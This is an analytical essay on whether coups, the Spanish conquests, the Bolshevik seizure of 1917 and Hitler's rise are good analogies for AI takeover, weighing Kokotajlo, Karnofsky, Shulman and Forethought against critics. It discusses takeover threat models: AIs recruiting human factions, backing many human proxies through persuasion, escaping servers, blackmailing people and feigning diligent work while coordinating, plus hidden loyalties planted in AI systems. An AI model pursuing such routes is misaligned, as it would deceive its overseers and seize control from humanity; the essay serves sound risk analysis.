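# Coups and revolutions as analogies for AI takeover, and the critiques of them

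## What does it mean to compare an AI takeover to a coup or a revolution?

An AI takeover is an event, or a series of events, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against the will of humans. None has happened, so people who want to judge whether one could happen look for the closest historical cases, usually ones in which a small group seized power over a much larger society. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman used the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Small bands of Spaniards had better weapons and could win local battles, but they could not have defeated the whole Aztec empire alone. They won because groups that already resented the Aztecs joined them, as the Spaniards had become a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to. Locals made up most of the army that defeated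 the empire, and the Spaniards later subjugated their allies too. Shulman thinks an AI could do something similar, with human factions doing much of the work of subjugating humanity while each pursued its own interests.

Other writers draw analogies to the Bolsheviks, to dictators who began in obscurity, or to slave soldiers who overthrew their owners. They tend to use "coup", "revolution" and "conquest" loosely, but the words are worth distinguishing because each implies something different about the prior position of whoever seizes power.

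### The terms

Shulman uses "AI takeover" to mean the overthrow of the world's governments "by force or by hook or by crook", which includes deception as well as violence. His definition excludes a future in which humanity freely decides that AIs are people too and shares power with them, and one in which people's own modified descendants end up in charge.

The AI in these scenarios is normally misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what its makers or users intended. Misalignment alone does not amount to a takeover. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users when its makers wanted honesty is misaligned but does not threaten a government.

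"Coup" has a more exact meaning, though political scientists took a while to agree on one. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), compared 14 earlier studies and found that seven of them admitted only soldiers or security forces as perpetrators, while others let in civilian factions or even mercenaries. Powell and Thyne took a middle course. For them a coup attempt is an illegal and overt move to unseat the sitting chief executive, made by soldiers or other elites who belong to the state apparatus. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. (They admit that the week is somewhat arbitrary.)

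Their examples show what each part of the definition does:

- Nepalese police who rose against their officers over bad food rations were mutineers, because they never challenged the prime minister.
- A Thai general who bluntly advised the prime minister to step down in 2008 was applying legal pressure.
- Senegal's prime minister led a real coup attempt in 1962, although he was a civilian and the army did not back him.
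- The Soviet plotters of 1991 removed Gorbachev for three days, so they failed.
- Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq in 1953 with help from the CIA, and that was a coup. The Tanzanian army drove out Idi Amin in 1979, and that was not, because the main actors were foreigners.

Nobody has to die for an event to qualify. Plots and rumours do not qualify, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

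Many events that people casually call coups don't meet these criteria. When Powell and Thyne checked older lists of coup attempts, they excluded 153 cases of insurgent fighting, 43 popular protests and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. They also excluded 52 cases in which a sitting leader had taken extra powers. Political scientists call this an autogolpe or self-coup. Writers on AI tend to call it an executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power.

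A revolution overthrows a regime and changes both who rules and the rules they govern by, usually with mass participation. Because of that participation, Powell and Thyne classify revolutions separately from coups. Many people call the Bolshevik takeover of October 1917 a coup, but it would not fit Powell and Thyne's definition of one because the Bolsheviks held no office in the government they overthrew. A slave revolt is an uprising of enslaved people against their owners. A conquest is the seizure of a society by an outside armed force.

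An AI takeover does not fully fit any of these categories. An AI that a ministry already uses to write its software and plan its logistics has an insider's access, but it holds no rank that would lead an officer to obey it. An AI that has copied itself out of its developer's servers and is bargaining with foreign governments looks more like Cortés. If it turns on the company that trained it, the slave revolt is the closer match. Choosing a label therefore also chooses the cases used for comparison, which may largely settle the argument before anyone has given a reason. A successful coup also replaces the chief executive of only one country, whereas Shulman's definition of AI takeover covers every government on Earth.

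### AI-enabled coups and AI takeovers

Humans could also seize power with AI as their instrument. That is an AI-enabled coup, and it is easy to confuse with a takeover by AI, because the two stories run almost in parallel. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for that research organisation, set the two side by side when they released the work in April 2025:

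| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the small group |

The most important difference is in the middle row. In the takeover column, the AI has to want power, or at least act as if it did. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek power and resources. The coup column doesn't depend on that thesis, because the one who wants power is a person.

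AI helps humans carry out a coup by doing work that people might refuse to do. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, and this dependence spreads power through a society. Forethought describes several ways advanced AI could end this dependence. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. Someone inside an AI company could build hidden loyalties into one generation of systems, which would then pass them on to the next, until the compromised systems were running military equipment. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

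Davidson said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that groups have historically seized countries through military coups, the removal of checks and balances, and armed uprisings, and that advanced AI could supercharge any of these routes. Powell and Thyne would count only the first as a coup, so the term "AI-enabled coup" covers more than their definition does.

Past coups are better evidence about people who use AI to seize power than about an AI that seizes power itself. A general who plots a coup with AI's help still has a general's motives, rank and friends, so the record of past coups applies directly, even if AI changes the odds. For a takeover by AI, that record is only an analogy, and anyone who relies on it has to argue that the features that mattered in human coups also hold for AI.

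Some cases fall between a human coup and an AI takeover. Forethought describes one in which people attempt a coup with AI systems that are secretly misaligned, and succeed for a while, until the systems seize power for themselves. Another involves a human proxy, a person through whom an AI acts or rises to power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the power of a twentieth-century dictator would be enough for an AI that planned to discard humans later. Such rulers could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, and modern surveillance should make it easier to control subordinates. If an AI installed such a ruler and he sincerely believed he was in charge, a workable test would be to count this as a human taking power only if he could actually redirect the AI or switch it off, and otherwise as an AI takeover.

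### What the comparison is for

People put these analogies to at least four uses, and an objection that sinks one of them may leave another untouched.

An analogy can show that something is possible. One real case of a small force overpowering a far larger society is enough to refute the claim that this can never happen. Such a case is called an existence proof, and Kokotajlo (2020) offered the conquistadors in roughly this spirit in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. An analogy can also supply a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar cases. For example, someone might work out what share of past coup attempts failed and expect AIs to fail about as often. An analogy can suggest a mechanism, as when Shulman takes from the conquest of Mexico the idea that an AI might let human factions do most of the fighting. It can also make a scenario vivid. Davidson,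 Finnveden and Hadshar tell an invented story in which the head of a government AI project has combat robots surround the White House, and readers can picture it because they have seen photographs of tanks outside presidential palaces.

These uses need different amounts of evidence. An existence proof needs only one case, but it supports only a very narrow conclusion. Cortés's victory shows that numbers alone do not decide such contests, but not that an AI would win one or would try. A base rate needs many cases, chosen without favouring famous successes, and a reason to think that the next case belongs with them. The failure rate will depend on how cases are defined, for example on whether rumoured plots count. A mechanism may be worth knowing about even if it has rarely worked, provided that the parts it relies on would also be present in the AI case. Vividness is not evidence, but having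 to supply concrete details may help a writer notice a missing step, such as who gave the robots their orders.

Much of the disagreement about these analogies comes from confusing their different uses. If a critic responds to an example meant only to show that something is possible by pointing out that most such expeditions failed, the objection misses the point, because a high failure rate shows only that success is unlikely. An enthusiast makes the same mistake by concluding from a single success that success is likely.

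### Who has made it

An early example is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). To show what harm a single superintelligence could do, Alexander argued that Hitler had taken over a continent through skill at oratory and a feel for people's darkest prejudices. He treated Hitler as a lower bound on what superhuman persuaders could achieve, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, as a lower bound for superhuman programmers with internet access. Hitler is the only historical leader the FAQ argues from, and it mentions him only in passing, without discussing the party, the economic crisis or the politicians that helped him into office.

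Kokotajlo's essay, published in March 2020 by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, shifted the comparison from a lone orator to a small expedition. Hanson (2022), an economist and sceptic, pointed out in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that firms and armies already live with the prospect of coups by their own managers, and that standard methods of preventing them usually seem to suffice. In an interview with Patel a year later, Shulman cited the conquistadors in support of the comparison, but also said that AIs still under their developers' control would find conspiracy far harder than any human plotters ever have, because training keeps pushing them to deliver whatever their human evaluators rate highly.

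In 2025 Forethought shifted attention to human plotters and institutions, which made the literature on actual coups directly relevant. Two essays from 2026 show that the comparison is still spreading. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026) assembles historical analogies for the danger from AI, beginning with asymmetries of power. Its author wrote it with extensive help from an AI system and considers it significant that a current system can help make this case. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* examines how Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, affects the odds of a human coup. In the near-term path it describes, which is less dramatic than Forethought's scenarios, plotters would try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI.

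### The standing objections

Critics of the analogy mostly point to disanalogies, which are differences between two cases that affect whether a conclusion about one applies to the other. Three come up repeatedly. The first is that coup-makers and conquerors wanted power, wealth or glory in the way that humans do, and an AI may not. The second is that people who seize states have usually had rank, comrades and a recognised place in the society they took over, or could at least acquire them, and an AI may not be able to. The third is that a human usurper inherits a working economy full of people who go on growing food and running power stations, whereas an AI that got rid of humans would have to maintain its own supply of chips and electricity.

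## What do small groups that seized large states prove about AI?

Some people doubt that an AI could win a contest with humanity, whatever its goals. It would begin in a laboratory with no army, no territory and little money, facing eight billion people with armies, territory and wealth. People often cite the conquistadors and the Bolsheviks in response because both groups also started with very little.

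Kokotajlo later explained that he wrote about the conquistadors in 2020 to answer a view he had heard from Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In his paraphrase, which Grace and Christiano might put more cautiously, an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. It must therefore either start out very strong, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Fast growth might come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but on this view the explosion would probably be spread across many places, so no single entity would pull ahead. In a popular version, which Kokotajlo calls "the China argument", China is far more capable than the cleverest person alive and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than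 the cleverest person to do it.

### The argument step by step

Kokotajlo's reply can be set out like this:

1. If a group needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over, then no group that starts with a tiny share of the power in a region can take over that region.
2. Some groups that started with a tiny share have taken over whole regions.
3. So a group does not need more power than everyone else combined before it can take over.
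4. An AI could have advantages over humans of the same kind as those groups had over their opponents, and at least as large.
5. So the fact that an AI starts with a tiny share of the world's power would not show that it can't take over.

The first three lines form an existence proof. The opposing view states a necessary condition, so a single exception refutes it. A historian can still dispute the second premise by arguing that the group was stronger than it looked, or that it never really took over. History can't establish the fourth premise, which is about what AIs will be like.

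Taking over a region also differs from taking over the world. Cortés came to Mexico from outside and could draw on ships, recruits and a legal system that the Aztecs could not reach. An AI trying to control the whole world would have no such outside base, except perhaps servers that nobody is monitoring.

### Three conquests

Kokotajlo writes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannons. Part of the difference probably comes from whether the sailors are counted. The Aztec empire had several million people, with perhaps 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan.

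Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way inland and allied with others. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the capital, where the Spaniards took Moctezuma hostage. The expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés. Pánfilo de Narváez led that force, though Kokotajlo writes that the governor landed in person. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez and enlisted the survivors. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

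The Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never managed to conquer. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. The city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with even fewer men, 168 soldiers. He arrived after an epidemic and just as a civil war was ending. Atahualpa, the victor of that war, agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed and captured him in an afternoon. Pizarro ruled through the captive emperor for months, killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals to take the city of Cusco, and then governed through puppets. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cusco. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves. The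 last independent Inca stronghold did not fall until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to rival merchants. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513 is therefore an overstatement.

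### Technology and cunning

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains much of this but not all of it. He imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. He guesses that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Europeans had gained from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa.

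He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly despite having a tiny share of the resources, only a modest edge in technology and cunning, very little knowledge of the place, and quarrels in its own ranks. He says better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough for an AI takeover, without swarms of self-replicating nanobots. Like Shulman, he thinks humans might do the fighting. One faction might take advice from AIs and win, but the AIs might be in charge by the end.

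The lesson about quarrels seems the weakest of the four. Kokotajlo infers from it that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other. But he says cunning only partly explains why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other, and he is vague about the other reasons.

He then tested his theory by writing down predictions, with probabilities, before reading a long nineteenth-century history of both American conquests. He posted the scores afterwards in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. Peru fitted his theory well, since Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Mexico fitted less well. Aztec intelligence about the Spaniards was much better than he had expected, and he marked his prediction that the Aztecs lacked diplomatic cunning as "unclear". He ranked horses first among the technologies,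 followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added that the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory.

The military historian Bret Devereaux gives technology far more of the credit. He holds that horses, steel or disciplined formations would each have given almost any Old World army an advantage, probably an overwhelming one, and that Indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology. When a commenter quoted Devereaux against him, Kokotajlo answered that the edge was small only "on paper": both armies were mostly men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and someone comparing their inventories in 1519 would not have predicted the result. He thinks people make the same mistake when they assume that somewhat better drones and rockets could not matter much.

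That is a fair reply. If Devereaux is right, the conquests show that a small force can win with a very large military advantage, but they no longer show that a modest one is enough. They still refute the rule about needing more power than everyone else, provided that "power" means people and wealth.

Kokotajlo also gives a case in which the weaker side was well informed. The Dutch had already warned the Japanese government when an American squadron arrived in the 1850s to force Japan to open up, and the man in charge stayed well away from the Americans. Japan kept its independence and modernised. Kokotajlo doesn't treat this as strong evidence, because Japan may also have been more united than the Incas, and the Americans less rapacious than Pizarro.

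### Disease

Kokotajlo had the most trouble with an objection from a commenter, Matthew Barnett, who argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Barnett cited estimates that these diseases killed 90 to 95% of the native population of the Americas. He also pointed to Africa, where people had resistance to the same diseases and Europeans conquered little before the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Incas.

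Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argued that if a conquistador's opponents were 10,000 times as strong as he was, a plague that removed 90% of their strength would leave them 1,000 times as strong, and his victory would still be astonishing. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses too. Another commenter suggested that Barnett must mean a loss of power of something like 99.9%.

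The difference matters a lot. A loss of 99.9% would turn odds of 10,000 to 1 into 10 to 1. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo says he would have guessed from a list of their equipment that the conquistadors could beat a force about ten times their size. On Barnett's figure, then, equipment would account for almost all of their success.

The chronology mostly supports Kokotajlo. The 90% figure describes the cumulative toll of many epidemics, and he puts the first wave nearer 50%. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans and seized Moctezuma, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. But the Aztecs had routed his forces and driven them out of the capital before smallpox struck it. No one knows whether he could have returned and won without smallpox. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*,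 Kokotajlo put the chance at definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%.

He bases that partly on the history's claim that Cortés ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. That claim comes largely from Cortés himself, who had good reason to tell the king he had been in control. The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Moctezuma was a captive for nearly that long.

Peru is a harder case for Kokotajlo because an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and the war over the succession had barely ended when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars are common, so a would-be conqueror can often find one. Barnett thought Kokotajlo had given up the interesting part of the thesis with this answer, because if small groups can take over only societies in complete disarray, people should worry about whatever causes the disarray,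 such as an AI-engineered pandemic.

Kokotajlo at first limited his essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that caveat after reading more history. He also proposed the Black Death as a test. It killed a third to a half of the people in much of Europe, and he predicted that small bands of outsiders mostly did not take over governments in the turmoil. They didn't, but the plague struck Europe's neighbours too, so there were no healthy outsiders ready to exploit it. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when only one side is immune.

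### Allies, ports and luck

At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, about 1% of the army on the Spanish side was Spanish. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk, citing Restall, stressed that the native peoples were hostile to each other and were looking for allies themselves. A Tlaxcalan might well have described the war as Tlaxcala's victory over an old enemy, with some foreign help.

This objection weakens the popular picture of the conquest more than the one about disease does. The whole winning coalition was about as large as the losing side, so nobody overcame odds of thousands to one. Kokotajlo accepts this and includes it in his model. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey, partly by offering them something to rally around, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

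I think his argument is strongest here because it adds a route to power that the opposing view leaves out. On that view, an entity must start strong or grow fast. Cortés did neither in the ordinary sense, but he recruited people who were already strong.

Critics also argued that "conquest" is the wrong word. In the discussion of *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, one said that Cortés and Pizarro toppled two fairly new and widely hated empires with local help, and that most people in the region came under Spanish control only much later. The Spaniards did worse against the Maya, who had no single centre to capture. Kokotajlo replied that a people has lost once it can no longer realistically drive the invaders out, even if the worst effects take a century to arrive. This definition is sensible for thinking about AI, but it is hard to apply. In Peru, Manco Inca came close enough to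 success in 1536 that the point of no return must fall some years after Atahualpa's capture.

Albuquerque's case avoids the problem of disease, but he captured trading ports rather than civilisations. Portuguese ships were better than any others in the region, and could probably sail against the monsoon winds when local fleets could not. Kokotajlo notes that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. Still, holding the chokepoints of a trade network gave Albuquerque much less than control over the future of everyone who traded on it.

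Another objection is that the cases are cherry-picked. Kokotajlo answers that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He also says he predicted that a third case existed before he looked for one and found Albuquerque. When pressed about failures, he guessed that there were one or two failed expeditions of similar size for every success, and commenters supplied examples such as Juan Ponce de León, who died after trying to settle Florida. Cherry-picking doesn't undermine the cases as proof that such conquests are possible, but it does weaken the explanation of why they succeeded. The three cases share weapons, methods and even personal advice, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

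### October 1917

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all attacked from outside, but the Bolsheviks took over the state they lived in. Their position may be closer to that of an AI that people already use.

When the tsar fell in February 1917, the Bolshevik party had perhaps 24,000 members. By October it claimed several hundred thousand, still a fraction of one percent of a country of more than 150 million. The majorities it had won in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets in September mattered more than the size of its membership. Many people obeyed these councils of workers and soldiers more readily than they obeyed the government.

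The Provisional Government was by then close to collapse. Nobody had elected it, it was continuing a war that most soldiers wanted to end, and it had fallen out with its army command in August. Many of the more than 150,000 men in Petrograd's garrison feared that the government would send them to the front. In the days before the seizure, most of the garrison's units agreed to take orders from a Bolshevik-controlled committee of the soviet.

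The seizure needed few people. Trotsky, who directed it, later estimated that no more than 25,000 to 30,000 took an active part. Over about two days they occupied the bridges, the railway stations, the telephone exchange and finally the Winter Palace, where a dwindling guard protected the ministers. Most of the garrison stayed in its barracks. The prime minister, Kerensky, left to find loyal troops and returned with several hundred Cossacks, but the Bolsheviks' forces stopped them outside the city.

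Most of the country did not support the Bolsheviks. In the November 1917 election for a Constituent Assembly, they won about a quarter of the vote, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won about 40%. But the Bolsheviks' support was concentrated in the places that mattered most for holding power. They took close to half the vote in Petrograd and Moscow and did very well among soldiers stationed near both cities. When the Assembly met in January 1918, the Bolsheviks closed it after a single sitting.

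The Bolsheviks seized the capital with a small force, but they needed an enormous one to hold the country. They had to win a civil war that lasted several years and in which millions died, mostly of hunger and disease. By 1920 the Red Army had about five million men, mostly conscripted peasants, and tens of thousands of former tsarist officers served in it. The Bolsheviks could raise this army because they already controlled the central cities, the arms depots and the railways.

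So October 1917 is a good counterexample to the rule that a group needs more power than everyone else *before* a takeover. It gives less support to the idea that a small force can also complete the takeover alone.

The Bolshevik case also shows that the word "power" is ambiguous. On paper the government had a far larger army in Petrograd than the Bolsheviks, but hardly anyone would fight for it, and it was the weaker side at the Winter Palace. If power means what a ruler can call on at the decisive moment, the winner almost always has more of it, and the rule about needing more power is close to a tautology. No historical case could refute the rule, but it couldn't reassure anyone either, because that kind of power can't be measured by counting soldiers, money and territory. If power means those countable resources, the rule makes a real prediction, which the Bolshevik victory shows to be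 false.

### Numbers instead of genius

Kokotajlo argues that a takeover doesn't require a majority of the power. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs might have the majority anyway. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, not a superhuman genius, and considers how many copies of it there would be.

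The calculation compares the cost of training such a system with the cost of running it. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and measures computing work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- Training the system takes about 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second.
- The computing power used for training could therefore run the system for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years.

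Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies on the same chips. He presents the figures as a simplified illustration, and the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact, since there would still be tens of millions of copies if each needed ten times as much computing power.

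Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop AIs by switching off their servers, because the AIs could recruit or blackmail humans into renting property for them, or appear to be hard at work for the company that runs them. He compares them to a population before a civil war, in which people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to act together. Even if humans kept the number of AIs small, he thinks a single one that escaped could make money, rent servers and multiply.

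Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the AIs acting together, which he openly assumes. He asks the reader to suppose that humans "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and leaves the reasons for other essays. Without that assumption, 300 million copies are no more a single force than 300 million people are. A large group that isn't coordinated can lose to a much smaller one, as Russia's peasants lost to the Bolsheviks.

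The two arguments are also slightly in tension. Kokotajlo's cases show that the larger side can lose, so a larger population of AIs could lose to humans who were better placed or better organised. The arguments fit together best as responses to different doubts, since Karnofsky's arithmetic challenges people who think that numbers decide such contests, while the example of Cortés challenges those who think that a small number of AIs would be harmless.

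Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use the Aztecs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but for another purpose. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, describes a story in the book in which Aztecs confidently await the Spanish, unaware that guns exist. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies*, they use the comparison to argue that people can't picture a superintelligence's weapons any better than an Aztec warrior could picture a gun. Quirk writes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* that the chapter contains several such meetings between groups with unequal technology, some real and some fictional.

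The small number of Spaniards hardly matters to this use of the analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs a wide and bewildering gap in technology, while Kokotajlo's needs a modest one, so the same war can't support both equally well. The gun is also an awkward example. Kokotajlo ranked guns below horses and steel, and said in his talk that the Spaniards' firearms took two minutes to reload. The Aztecs did suffer from not knowing what cannons and cavalry could do. They learned fairly quickly, but only by losing battles, and an opponent that won outright at the first attempt would give no one the chance to learn.

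### From possible to likely

If Cortés or the Bolsheviks started with a tiny share of the power, then starting out weak is not a good reason to call an AI takeover impossible. A sceptic can still argue that a takeover is very unlikely, since one success is compatible with a success rate of one in two thousand.

Kokotajlo sometimes uses his cases to argue for more than the possibility of takeover. Looking back on the essay in 2021, he complained that a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave "a mere 40%" chance of full takeover, even supposing that misaligned AIs had escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Carlsmith's estimate already treats takeover as possible, so to argue for a higher number, Kokotajlo would need to show how often forces in a comparable position win. His figure of one or two failures for each success is a start, but it is only a guess, and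 it concerns sixteenth-century expeditions.

The other difficulty is that an AI differs from a human conqueror. Besides the usual disanalogies of motive, social position and the need for living subjects, some differences favour the AI. It could keep copies of itself elsewhere and so survive the loss of one, unlike a Spaniard who drowned during the flight from Tenochtitlan. But an AI may also be easier to stop, since the governor of Cuba had to send an army to stop Cortés, while the people who run an AI may only have to cut the power.

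## Could an AI gain power by persuasion, as dictators who began in obscurity did?

If people can stop an AI by cutting off its electricity, it may do better to win them over than to fight them. Cortés led soldiers and the Bolsheviks had armed supporters in the capital, but in 1919 Adolf Hitler was a thirty-year-old corporal with no money and no political party. By 1933 he was chancellor of Germany. If he rose to power through persuasion, an AI more persuasive than any human might gain similar power without weapons.

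### Backing many humans at once

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this at length. It grew out of a debate with a friend who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". The friend argued that a society isn't taken over suddenly, the way a computer can be hacked, because people notice when something strange is happening, adapt to it and push back.

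The post replies that if Hitler, Lenin or Bonaparte could do it, so could a superintelligence. Its argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People who began with little power have taken over large states.
2. They did so largely through political skill and deliberate effort.
3. An AI could have at least as much political skill, and could put it at the service of a human proxy.
4. Most people who try this fail, but an AI could back many proxies at once and give more help to those who make progress.
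5. So an AI could probably get one of its proxies to the top of a state.

The writer expects a superintelligence to have much faster options, and offers this one as a lower bound.

Bonaparte is a poor example of gaining power by persuasion, because by the time of his 1799 coup he was the most famous general in France, and soldiers cleared the legislature for him. The post acknowledges in a footnote that he was more of an opportunist than the other two.

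One objection the post considers is that political economy limited even dictators. It replies that they could still order whatever weapons they needed. A more serious objection is that Hitler and Lenin were lucky to live in times that magnified their influence, which nobody can reliably arrange. The post answers that an AI could also spend years failing until a crisis came, and that AI may itself cause the crisis, for example by putting many people out of work. It adds that much of Leninism is advice on how to destabilise a stable society.

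It also argues that open, scheming ambition is rare in the general population and common among dictators, so dictators must have been successfully optimising for something. This inference is weaker than it looks. Everyone who wins a lottery bought a ticket, but chance decides which ticket-buyers win. Similarly, the ambition of dictators shows that people rarely come to rule a country without trying to, but not how much skill decides which of the many who try will succeed.

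The portfolio is the post's best answer to the problem of luck, because it works even if luck decides nearly everything. Suppose, for illustration, that each proxy independently has a one in a thousand chance of ending up in charge of a country. The chance that at least one of *n* proxies succeeds is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 10% for a hundred proxies and 63% for a thousand.

But the proxies' chances of success would be correlated. In a calm decade nearly all of them would fail, and in a crisis several might compete for the same job. A large number of proxies would also be harder to hide. If each had an independent 1% chance of exposing the whole scheme, a hundred would have a 63% chance of exposing it, and a thousand almost certainly would. An AI could reduce that risk by not telling its proxies what they were part of, though it would then have less control over them.

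### Is persuasion more than words?

Several readers of the post doubted that AI would be that persuasive any time soon. One argued that persuasion has long affected people's chances of having children, so evolution has probably optimised the human mind heavily for it, but not for mathematics. On this view, superhuman AI mathematicians should arrive long before superhuman persuaders. The same reader admitted that language models already did well at Supreme Court arguments and on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another reader replied that the forum's users expect careful, well-researched debate, which is a different skill from raw persuasion.

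One commenter compared Charles Manson, who controlled his followers through drugs and power games, with Daryl Davis, who talked people into leaving the Ku Klux Klan. Neither relied mainly on showing people that a course of action would get them what they wanted. The effect of words also depends on whether they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or something the listener takes to be an AI. An AI has no body to intimidate people with and no standing in their group, and it can't share a prison cell or a meal with them.

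Others thought an AI could get around this by testing arguments on a simulated person until one worked, by using images and voices as well as text, or by persuading somebody charismatic to help. The last option again relies on a human proxy, who has a body and a reputation. The AI would then need to be good at persuading only a few well-chosen people, who could persuade the crowds.

### What Hitler's speeches achieved

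Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* attributes Hitler's rise to his oratory, as did many of Hitler's contemporaries, including the German officials who banned him from speaking.

Oratory probably did win Hitler control of his party. He joined a tiny group in Munich in 1919, became its main attraction and was its leader within two years. He then failed for most of a decade. In November 1923 he tried to seize power by force, and the police ended the attempt within a day. Selb and Munzert (2018) recount in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* that he decided in prison that the party would have to compete in elections instead. After his release at the end of 1924, he gave an inflammatory speech at the party's relaunch. Bavaria promptly banned him from speaking for two years, and many other German states banned him too. Attendance at party meetings fell, and by March 1927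 the Bavarian government thought him harmless enough to lift its ban. The friend's view of power fits these years well, since the authorities saw a threat, reacted and contained it.

At the election of May 1928, after Hitler had been free to speak in Bavaria for more than a year, the Nazis won less than 3% of the national vote. Then came the Depression. Registered unemployment had averaged about 1.4 million in 1928, and it reached 6 million in early 1932. Parliament could not form a stable majority, so chancellors governed by presidential decree. The Nazi vote followed:

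| Parliamentary election | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 (Hitler already chancellor) | 43.9% |

Selb and Munzert tried to measure how much of this rise was due to Hitler's speeches. They collected data on 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Hitler did not choose his venues at random, so comparing places he visited with places he didn't would be misleading. They instead matched areas within ten kilometres of a speech to similar areas without one, based on factors such as the size of the electorate, the earlier Nazi vote, the strength of the local party and the distance to an airfield. Then they compared how the vote changed in each pair from one election to the next.

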